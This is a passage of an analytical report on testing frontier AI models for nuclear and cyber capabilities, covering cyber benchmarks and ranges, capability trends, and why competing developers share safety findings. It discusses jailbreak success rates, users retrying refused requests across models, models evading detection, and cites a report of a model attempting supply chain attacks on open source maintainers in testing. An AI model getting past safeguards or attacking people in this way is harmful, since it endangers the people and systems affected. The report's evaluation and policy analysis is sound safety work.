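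The narrower label describes more accurately what Anthropic tests. It also means that no threshold in the policy requires the company to hold back a model because of the information it can provide about nuclear weapons. Anthropic says that the report covers only its highest-priority catastrophic risks and that it handles other concerns through its usage rules and safeguards. The nuclear classifier is one such safeguard and doesn't depend on a threshold.

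Developers could write a public test on related subjects, as they already do in chemistry. The *Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy*, the question set Amazon uses, covers knowledge someone would need before or alongside weapons work and leaves out anything too sensitive to publish. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses its chemistry questions, on which the models it compares score between 58.6% and 78.2%. The report cautions that these questions don't directly test whether a model could help develop or use a chemical weapon.

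The nearest nuclear equivalent may be *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a benchmark of competence in nuclear science. A very low score could help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score would be only weak evidence of one, since many students and reactor engineers know the same science and can't build a bomb.

Other tests with "nuclear" in their names do not measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios to study what models advise governments to do about nuclear escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, how often the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use depended partly on which state they were advising. This is a serious concern for armed forces that use AI.

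### Small risk or secret results?

The public record may be thin because the risk is small. The basic science of nuclear weapons is 80 years old, and *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Briefly's copy of a WIRED article, describes making them as "a solved problem". North Korea built them without help from a chatbot. This explanation is convincing in the case of small terrorist groups, because even with a perfect design from a model they would still need uranium or plutonium, which is hard to obtain. Secret test results are unlikely to change that.

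The argument is weaker for governments. Enriching uranium and extracting plutonium are difficult engineering problems, so even a state with money and time needs knowledge to produce the material. North Korea built nuclear weapons without an AI model, but a model might have saved it years. Anthropic says the NNSA assessed its models for "nuclear proliferation risks", which include the spread of weapons to more countries. Developers' own thresholds now rarely mention states, which could gain the most from nuclear help.

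Secrecy is less of an excuse for not testing for radiological weapons capabilities than for nuclear ones, because the main obstacle to building a radiological weapon is getting the material rather than learning secret physics. Developers could adapt the planning exercises they already run for biological weapons and keep the sensitive details private.

Alternatively, the tests may have found something worrying that outsiders don't know about. Anthropic kept releasing stronger models after the NNSA began testing, which suggests that the agency found nothing bad enough to stop a release. But Anthropic and the NNSA also thought it worth building a classifier. Both facts are compatible with anything from a negligible risk to a moderate one that safeguards can contain. The models Axios named are from 2024, so even a full set of results for them would be a poor guide to the much stronger models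 of late 2026.

The low estimate for small groups is therefore based on the difficulty of obtaining the material, not on any published test. For states, the public evidence doesn't support a confident estimate either way. The NNSA could help by publishing a one-line verdict on each model without revealing the questions or answers. But if it reported that a model gives significant help, would-be weapons makers would know which model to use. If it published only the reassuring verdicts, people would soon infer that a model without one had done worse.

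## Testing for advanced cyber capabilities

Cyber tests largely avoid the secrecy and physical work that hamper tests for nuclear and biological weapons. Software can often check whether an attack worked. But some tests resemble a real attack much more closely than others. The table below starts with the least realistic kind.

| Kind of test | Example | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
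| Puzzles | Cybench | Separate security skills | Combining those skills in a long operation |
| Known flaws in real software | CyberGym | Triggering a flaw from a description of it | Finding the flaw, and often doing anything useful with it |
| Simulated networks | The Last Ones | Planning and carrying out an attack over many steps | People defending the network |
| Unknown flaws in real software | Searches of browsers and operating systems | Finding and exploiting weaknesses that nobody has fixed | A fixed answer key that would allow fair comparisons |

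### Puzzles and known flaws

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The Cybench benchmark has 40 professional-level challenges of this kind from four competitions, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 40 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

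The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on its own cyber challenges, which have four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

In capture-the-flag exercises, a model looks for a hidden flag, which a real attacker doesn't have. In its February 2026 report on cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum also warns that models may have seen published solutions to these exercises during training.

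CyberGym tests AI models on 1,507 flaws that programmers have already fixed in real software. The model reads a description of a flaw and must write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague and suspects that the strongest models have effectively reached the maximum score.

Crashing a program is usually much easier than taking control of it. A harder test, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws, and a model succeeds on one only if it uses the flaw to run code of its choosing. Its creators estimate that 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this, so Epoch AI treats 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score. A model that exploits 292 flaws therefore scores 33% on the raw count but 50% on Epoch AI's scale.

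GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on an exploit test that OpenAI built using flaws from June to August 2026 to rule out memorised answers, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, an older public test, and the drop may be partly because the newer flaws are harder to exploit.

Developers count successes differently. Many tests score a single attempt, while OpenAI counts one of its simulated networks as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, then

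**chance of at least one success in 16 attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^16**

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about an 81% chance of solving the network under OpenAI's rule. The 81% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and the 10% figure to one whose first failure would raise the alarm.

### Attacks over many steps

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The results below come from AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

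| Model | Average steps completed | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None in 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not reported | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 3 of 10 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* points out that the gains were not limited to a single family of models, since GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI. Scores can also rise without the release of a new model, as they did with the newer version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to establish that this version was twice as reliable as the earlier one.

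When a takeover requires many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often a model completes it. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success and that one failure ends the attempt. A model must then succeed at each step 96.3% of the time to finish all 32 steps in 30% of attempts, and 98.4% of the time to finish them in 60%. Models can often recover from a failed step, so the calculation only illustrates why results on a cyber range can improve suddenly.

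AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, involves the systems that run industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, getting stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both ranges are easier to attack than real networks usually are. The model starts with access to the network, which contains deliberate weaknesses. There are no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. However, AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

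The missing alerts may matter a great deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security lab Irregular, found that Astra succeeded on all of the lab's separate network-attack tasks, up from 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. At least in these tests, the newer model was better at attacking networks but about the same at evading detection.

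### A network with no planted way in

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and software on individual machines automatically looks for malicious activity. The model has to obtain an administrator's credentials for the research section, and AISI did not deliberately leave a route to them.

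On December 1, 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
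|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

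An error in the network's set-up let the models reach internal services without first breaking into its outward-facing machines, although they still had no login details. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether they could have got in from outside. But AISI doesn't report that GPT-5.6 Sol faced a different set-up, so the error probably doesn't explain why the newer models succeeded and Sol failed.

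AISI also switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and disabled the models' safeguards. The simulated network was small, nobody was watching it for intruders, and it had no cloud services, which most real companies depend on. Even so, AISI considers the results a minimum, because a bigger budget, better supporting software or human guidance might improve them.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC, responded in its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Help Net Security, he said the test neither proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation nor shows that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn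 of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he was concerned because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### Unknown flaws in real software

In the most realistic tests, a model looks for unreported flaws in software that people use. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found several unknown flaws in an operating system. Within 12 hours it had also written a working exploit that gave a user more control of the machine than the system should allow, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket. OpenAI reported the flaws but is withholding the product names while some systems may still be vulnerable.

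Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and successfully attacked browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Results from searches of real software are hard to compare because nobody knows how many flaws are left to find. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Afterwards, reports of high-severity and critical flaws at 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI.

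Part of this rise probably came from effort rather than ability. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library already checked thoroughly with other AI tools. The library's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than those tools.

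Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but not clearly much better at finding them. The two skills reinforce each other, because a model that can write a working exploit can show that a suspected flaw is real. Human reviewers then have fewer false alarms to investigate.

### The cyber time horizon

AISI tracks progress across models using the cyber time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need, however long the model takes. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

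AISI calculates the trend in four steps:

1. It estimates how long each task takes an expert. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others.
2. It runs the models on the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. It uses their success rates to estimate the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

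The curve has this form:

**horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t ÷ doubling time in months)**

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Starting from 16 minutes, task length would reach about two hours after two years at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

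| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 45 minutes | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| After two years | 2 hours 8 minutes | About 9 hours |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell by how much, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. AISI also could not tell whether the two models represented a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

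Leaving out any single model changes the 4.7-month doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's separate tests of software engineering. The absolute time horizons are less reliable, because the token limit makes models look weaker than they are and people have completed few of the longest tasks under timed conditions. A horizon of several hours doesn't mean that a model could spend those hours successfully attacking a defended network.

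### On trend or ahead of it?

In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole said that the cyber abilities of the newest models "do not represent an unexpected jump in capability". He, AISI and Epoch AI each used a different measure, which may explain why his statement seems to contradict AISI.

| Source | Measure | Expected trend | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meserole | Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 87% by early 2026 | 93%, slightly above |
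| Meserole | Unknown flaws found by AI systems since 2024 | No numerical forecast | In line with earlier growth |
| AISI | Length of cyber tasks completed with 80% reliability | Doubling every 8, then 4.7 months | Substantially above both |
| Epoch AI | Combined score on about 15 cyber tests | Straight line since early 2025 | About 7 months ahead |

Meserole's first measure is a weak test for a jump in cyber ability. SWE-bench Verified measures software engineering, a related but different skill. Its scores also cannot exceed 100%, so no model could have beaten the 87% forecast by more than 13 points. A score of 93% is only six points above the forecast, but it means that the model failed about half as many tasks as forecast.

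His second measure is a history of discoveries. An AI system found a flaw in a widely used database in 2024, researchers used AI to find 15 previously unknown flaws in the spring of 2025, and Google reported about 20 that summer. These examples show that the ability didn't appear suddenly in 2026, but we can't use them to measure how fast it was growing, because the searches covered different software and presumably had different budgets.

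Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 3 to 13 months ahead, with 90% confidence. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead. Some of the public argument arose because people compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as strong. The version Anthropic gave to Glasswing participants was considerably better.

Meserole warned about the risks in his testimony, but his main point was that policymakers should have seen these abilities coming, and the earlier discoveries support it. However, Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend on both measures designed for cyber ability, so AISI has the better case on the pace of change.

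Later results have strengthened that case. AISI says progress in 2026 exceeded its forecasts even though it kept raising them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI said in December there was no evidence that the acceleration would slow. A missed forecast about one cyber range is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but it shows that even specialists who followed the subject closely had expected slower progress.

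### From High to Critical in seven months

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. In September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. AISI later said that both Astra models' behaviour on Zero Energy supported OpenAI's judgement that they meet that threshold.

These decisions affected access to the models' cyber abilities more than access to the models themselves. In February OpenAI also introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for trusted security professionals. It released Astra to a limited set of organisations first and announced plans to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers within days. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities.

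Other users get a version that refuses more requests. OpenAI reports that in tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

The improvement is large, but 8.5% of those requests still succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also monitors what users do across conversations, since repeated attempts may reveal what someone is trying to achieve even if each request looks harmless.

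Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, but the company restricted the April version of Mythos Preview to Glasswing participants. Restricting access can leave out some of the people who need help most. The Frontier Model Forum notes that small organisations may lack the staff to pass strict vetting. Vetting can also fail, because applicants can fake credentials and legitimate organisations may employ someone who intends harm.

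Restrictions also delay the spread of these capabilities for only a limited time. In a recent test, AISI found that the best openly downloadable models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. If that gap holds, a model comparable to Astra could be available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. Users can run such a model without the developer's monitoring and remove many of its safeguards. Meserole warns that developers can catch up faster by training a model on a stronger model's answers, which transfers the stronger model's abilities without its protections.

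### When both sides gain the same skill

The Frontier Model Forum says cyber thresholds are hard to set and apply partly because cyber capabilities are dual use. A test can show that a model is good at finding flaws, but not whether releasing it would help attackers more than defenders.

An organisation can prevent an attack by installing a security fix before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw it repairs. Suppose the organisation takes 14 days to install the fix and attackers need 20 days to develop the attack. If a model cuts the attackers' time to one day, the organisation is exposed for 13 days, unless it also uses AI to install fixes faster. This is why a model's ability to exploit flaws can matter more than its ability to find them, and why Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days.

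Defenders have some advantages, because they can inspect their own code and settings and can start before an attacker knows about a flaw. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used frontier models to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems and then corrected what they found. But every organisation has to install fixes for itself, and small water companies, hospitals and local governments often run old systems with few security staff.

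Cheaper attacks could make these organisations targets for the first time. A profit-seeking attacker has a reason to proceed when

**chance of success × gain from success > cost of the attempt**

Suppose a break-in has a 10% chance of bringing in $10,000, for an expected gain of $1,000. It would be worth spending a few hundred dollars on computing to attempt it, but not $20,000 on a specialist's time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168, although this excludes the cost of getting into a network from outside and getting around the model's safeguards.

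Another difficulty is that the baseline keeps changing. Programmers fix old flaws and introduce new ones, and a skill that is advanced today may be routine for defenders in two years. The Forum adds that companies haven't agreed on what counts as the best available security, even though several thresholds refer to "hardened" targets. Astra broke into a network that AISI calls hardened, but Irregular did not see it succeed against any fully hardened target. Both findings can be correct because the targets were different, but OpenAI's Critical threshold also depends on what "hardened" means.

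Most cyber tests also measure only what a model can do alone, whereas many thresholds refer to uplift, meaning how much the model helps a person with limited skills. AISI did not test how much either Astra model would help a human attacker. This gap matters less as models carry out more of an attack themselves, since a beginner may then need to do little more than choose a target.

### Evidence from real attackers

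Developers can check their assumptions about cyber risk against real attacks, which they can't do for biological weapons. State-linked groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI at every main stage of an attack, according to Meserole, who draws on reports by Google and Anthropic. In 2025 one group developed malicious software that used an AI model to write parts of its code while running. Less skilled criminals have used AI to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it to others.

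In late 2026, separate AI-assisted attacks hit larger targets: the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, The Jakarta Post reports. Engadget reports that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack.

Such cases show that attackers find the models useful, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm the models add. "AI-assisted" can describe anything from a better-written fraudulent email to an attack that a model carried out alone, and some of these attackers would have succeeded anyway. Developers also know only about the misuse they detect on their own services, so they largely miss attackers who run downloaded models.

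A single developer rarely has enough information to judge how much its model added to an attack. It can see what a user asked the model to do, but may never learn whether the attack worked. The victim can see the damage but often doesn't know which model the attacker used. If the attacker used several models, each developer has only part of the record.

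## Why competing developers share what they find

Developers have a reason to share information after an attack because records are incomplete, but they also have reasons to talk before anyone has misused a model. Competition gives them a reason to hold back, since a company that reports a dangerous ability shows its rivals how good its newest model is.

### Warning time

A capability that one developer finds in its model will probably appear in other companies' models before long. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index measures models' general ability by combining results from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. After that, 17 models held the lead through June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks.

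But rivals usually need longer than seven weeks to catch up. Epoch AI counts any gain as a change of leader, even a statistically insignificant one, and the new leader sometimes comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and then its o1 led for another 98, so the company was in front for 194 days.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. This counts an open model as having caught up once it is no longer significantly worse than an earlier leader. If the open model must have a higher estimated score, the lag is six months. Even six months may be an underestimate, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

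The four-to-seven-month lag in cyber mentioned earlier comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a newer estimate of six to seven months.

| Who catches up | Ability | Time behind the leader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next leading model, often a rival's | General | About 7 weeks (median) | Epoch AI |
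| Best open-weight models | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight models | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Best open-weight models | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese models, since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |

None of these figures covers biology or chemistry, and AISI warns against carrying its cyber result over to other fields.

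A company that hears early about a rival's finding can run the same test on its own models during training and have filters ready before release. Other defenders can also use a head start. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the surge in reported software flaws after Project Glasswing continued into June, when 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the earlier monthly record. But Anthropic had given its partners the model itself, so the figure is weak evidence of how much one developer gains from hearing about another's finding.

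The value of a private warning also depends on how much earlier it arrives than the public one. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before release. A rival that heard about a worrying result on the first day of that access would have had about three weeks' more notice than one that waited for the system card. Three extra weeks is a useful addition to a lead of seven weeks, but a modest one to a lead of six months. Private warnings matter most when a developer holds a model back, because the public may then learn nothing for a long time.

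### Tests that nobody can publish

A good test of weapons knowledge takes specialists time to write, and publishing it would spoil the test and might help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum plans to use its exchange for tools of this kind, which *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes as too sensitive to release publicly. If six firms each wrote one test and shared it with the others, each would have six tests after writing only one.

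Outside suppliers already provide some of this benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic both use SecureBio's virology questions without having to get them from each other. But a supplier often can't provide what a developer learns from running a test, such as which prompts brought out the model's full ability, which tools it needed, and which setting gave away the answer. Companies seldom publish their failed attempts in detail, so a rival may spend weeks repeating them.

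Sharing could help even more with trials that involve people, which are usually too small to rule out luck. In the earlier example, 5 of 20 novices succeeded with a model's help and 2 of 20 without it. If six firms each got that result and combined their data, 30 of 120 novices would have succeeded with help and 12 of 120 without it. Luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The firms would have to agree in advance to use similar tasks and models of similar strength.

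The drawback of sharing tests is that developers who use the same test will miss the same things. If six companies write their own tests for a dangerous skill, one of them may notice what the others missed. If they all rely on one test and it measures the wrong skill, all six will reach the same false conclusion and be reassured that they agree. Firms would do better to keep writing their own tests while also exchanging them.

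### The user who goes elsewhere

When a model refuses a dangerous request, the user can try another company's model. Suppose six models each refuse 90% of such requests, and that each refusal is independent of the others. A user who tries all six then has this chance of getting an answer:

**chance that at least one model answers = 1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47%**

The other rows below use the same calculation with different invented refusal rates.

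| Refusal rates | Chance that at least one model answers |
|---|---|
| All six refuse 90% | 47% |
| One improves to 99%, five stay at 90% | 42% |
| All six refuse 99% | 6% |
| Five refuse 99%, one refuses 50% | 52% |

If one of six companies cuts its own failures by 90% and the others change nothing, the overall risk barely falls, and one careless company can undo the work of the other five. A developer that finds a better filter therefore has some reason to share it, at least if it cares about preventing an attack and not only about whether its own model contributes to one. In practice, the companies' failures are not independent, because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on several. This makes a warning about the jailbreak more useful, since it can help all six companies fix the same weakness.

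The argument weakens once an open-weight model can do the task. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, the testers asked again. Using an open model can also be cheaper. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

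The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly did not cover open-weight models as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Coordinated refusals among closed developers therefore mainly limit access to abilities that open models still lack, which are also the most dangerous ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in cyber when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The protection lasts months rather than years for any one ability, but it extends to new abilities as the strongest closed models improve.

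### Each developer sees a part

A careful attacker might ask each of three companies' models for help with a different step. Suppose 10 million people use all three services, and each company can see one warning sign that 1% of innocent users also show. Each company would flag 100,000 innocent people, far too many to investigate. If the signs were independent, only about ten innocent people would show all three.

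Real warning signs are not independent, because a vaccine researcher might well show all three. Companies would also have to match accounts belonging to the same person, which means exchanging personal data about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The Forum's published categories don't clearly cover this case, since a customer who only asks questions is not trying to break into a model or tamper with it. For now, the case for pooling evidence about methods of misuse is stronger than the case for pooling evidence about individual people. One company can describe a pattern of misuse, and the others can look for it in their own records.

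Governments also hold evidence that developers lack. An intelligence agency may know which groups are looking for weapons materials, but it needs the developer to tell it what the newest model could do for them. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes an informal arrangement in which a developer tells an agency about a new capability or early red-teaming results. Governments share knowledge with developers too, as when the nuclear agency provided a list of warning signs that Anthropic turned into a classifier. This is probably the hardest of the four reasons to dispute, since a company can't get an intelligence agency's information by doing more testing.

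### What to share, and when

Most of these reasons favour telling others early, but early information is also the most commercially sensitive. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) examines what developers could disclose to the public and to their home governments. The paper builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Its proposals cover only the period before and during training, and the last row of the table adds what the Forum's members exchange about finished models.

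| Stage | What a developer could share | Who could use it | Why it might keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Start and end dates, amount of computation | Testers and government agencies that need to plan | Rivals could change their own release plans and estimate its costs |
| Before training | Whether the data include biological sequences | Anyone judging biological risk | The data are valuable, and details may invite copyright lawsuits |
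| Before training | Expected capability, and any threshold it may reach | Governments preparing for new risks | Rivals learn how good the model will be |
| Before training | Who will test the model, for how long and with what support | Outside testers, and firms that want to match good practice | Little reason, since system cards reveal much of this later |
| During training | How it watches for unexpected abilities | Governments and the public | Details may expose security weaknesses |
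| After testing | Results, tests and jailbreaks | Other developers | Details may help an attacker |

Several of these items can be checked against one another. Computation, training time and dataset size together give a rough prediction of a model's ability. If a company announces a very large training run but predicts only a small gain, a government can ask it to explain the mismatch.

Belfield argues that the extra paperwork would cost little compared with the training run, because the company must already know when, where and how it will train. He also expects disclosure to improve testing, because if one company announces that it will run an expensive uplift study, others may feel pressure to match it. This seems plausible for companies that care about their reputation for safety, but only if the announcement is public.

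Governments and outside testers can make better use of the first few items than rival developers can. Rivals could use a release date to get ahead, and private exchanges of such facts between competitors raise questions under competition law. After testing, sharing with rivals becomes useful because they can check their own models for the same weakness and fix it.

### Six firms and a temptation

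Even if everyone gains from sharing, each firm may do better by listening and saying nothing. A small model with invented figures makes the problem clear. Six firms decide in each round whether to share. Sharing costs a firm 3, through staff time, legal risk and lost commercial advantage, and it gives 1 to each of the other five. A firm's result in one round is therefore:

**result = number of other firms that share − 3 if the firm itself shares**

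| Other firms that share | Result if the firm shares | Result if it keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |

If all six share, each gains 2. But a firm gains 3 more by keeping quiet, whatever the others do. If the firms deal with one another only once, nobody shares and everyone ends with 0.

Repeated dealing can change this. Suppose each firm values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one, and all sharing ends for good as soon as one firm holds back. A firm that keeps sharing gets 2 now, 2*d* in the next round, 2*d*² in the one after, and so on, which adds up to 2 ÷ (1 − *d*). A firm that holds back gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when

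**2 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 5, so d ≥ 0.6**

The 0.6 is the cost of sharing divided by what a firm receives from the others (3 ÷ 5). If the cost falls to 1, a *d* of 0.2 is enough. If it rises above 5, a firm loses money by sharing even when everyone takes part. The Forum says sharing quickly loses its value if firms fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, each of which raises the cost in the model. The Forum's rule that recipients may use what they hear only for safety and security should lower that cost.

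The calculation assumes that everyone notices when a firm holds back, but outsiders can't easily tell that a company has kept a finding to itself. If the others have a chance *q* of noticing in any round, the condition becomes

**d ≥ 3 ÷ (3 + 2q)**

With a 50% chance of noticing, *d* must be at least 0.75, and with a 25% chance, about 0.86. If nobody ever notices, sharing can't survive unless firms value the future as much as the present. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, reports Elon Musk's proposal that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. This would make silence much easier to detect, but it would also make taking part less attractive, because rivals would get to examine an unreleased product.

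The six firms in the model are equal, but real firms are not. A firm far ahead of the rest has more to share and less to learn. If each of the other five firms' contributions is worth only 0.5 to it, it gains 2.5 from the exchange but gives up 3, so it has no reason to stay. The leads that Epoch AI measured are short, which gives a leading company a reason to stay, since it may need a rival's warning next year. A company that expects to stay ahead permanently has no such reason, and an exchange might lose its most important member when that member's findings matter most.

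The model also assumes that firms punish a lapse in sharing permanently. This hurts the firms that impose the punishment, so real partners would probably forgive a lapse, and a firm might count on that. Nor does the model explain how sharing begins. If no firm is sharing, none gains by going first, so something outside the model has to get sharing started. Finally, the figures count only the firms' own gains. If an attack would mostly harm other people, sharing can be worth far more to society than to the firms, and they will share less than everyone else would want.

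### News that speeds up the race

Telling rivals about a capability may encourage them to build it. Once a company knows that a result is possible, it can move staff and computing power towards it with less fear of failure. Belfield expects companies to worry that rivals who learn their schedules will change plans to compete.

Sharing the finding without the method reduces this problem. A developer can tell others that models of a certain strength pass a certain test, and describe the filter it built, without explaining how it trained the model. But a rule about permitted uses can't make a research director forget what the safety team has learned, and outsiders could almost never prove a breach. The objection is strong when a model is secret and months from release, and warning only the government may then be better. It is weak when the model is finished and about to be released, because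 rivals will soon learn what it can do anyway.

### Reputation and regulation

Companies may also share to look responsible, or to shape the rules that others must follow. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, said the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the standards for everyone else. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, voiced a similar suspicion about "moat digging".

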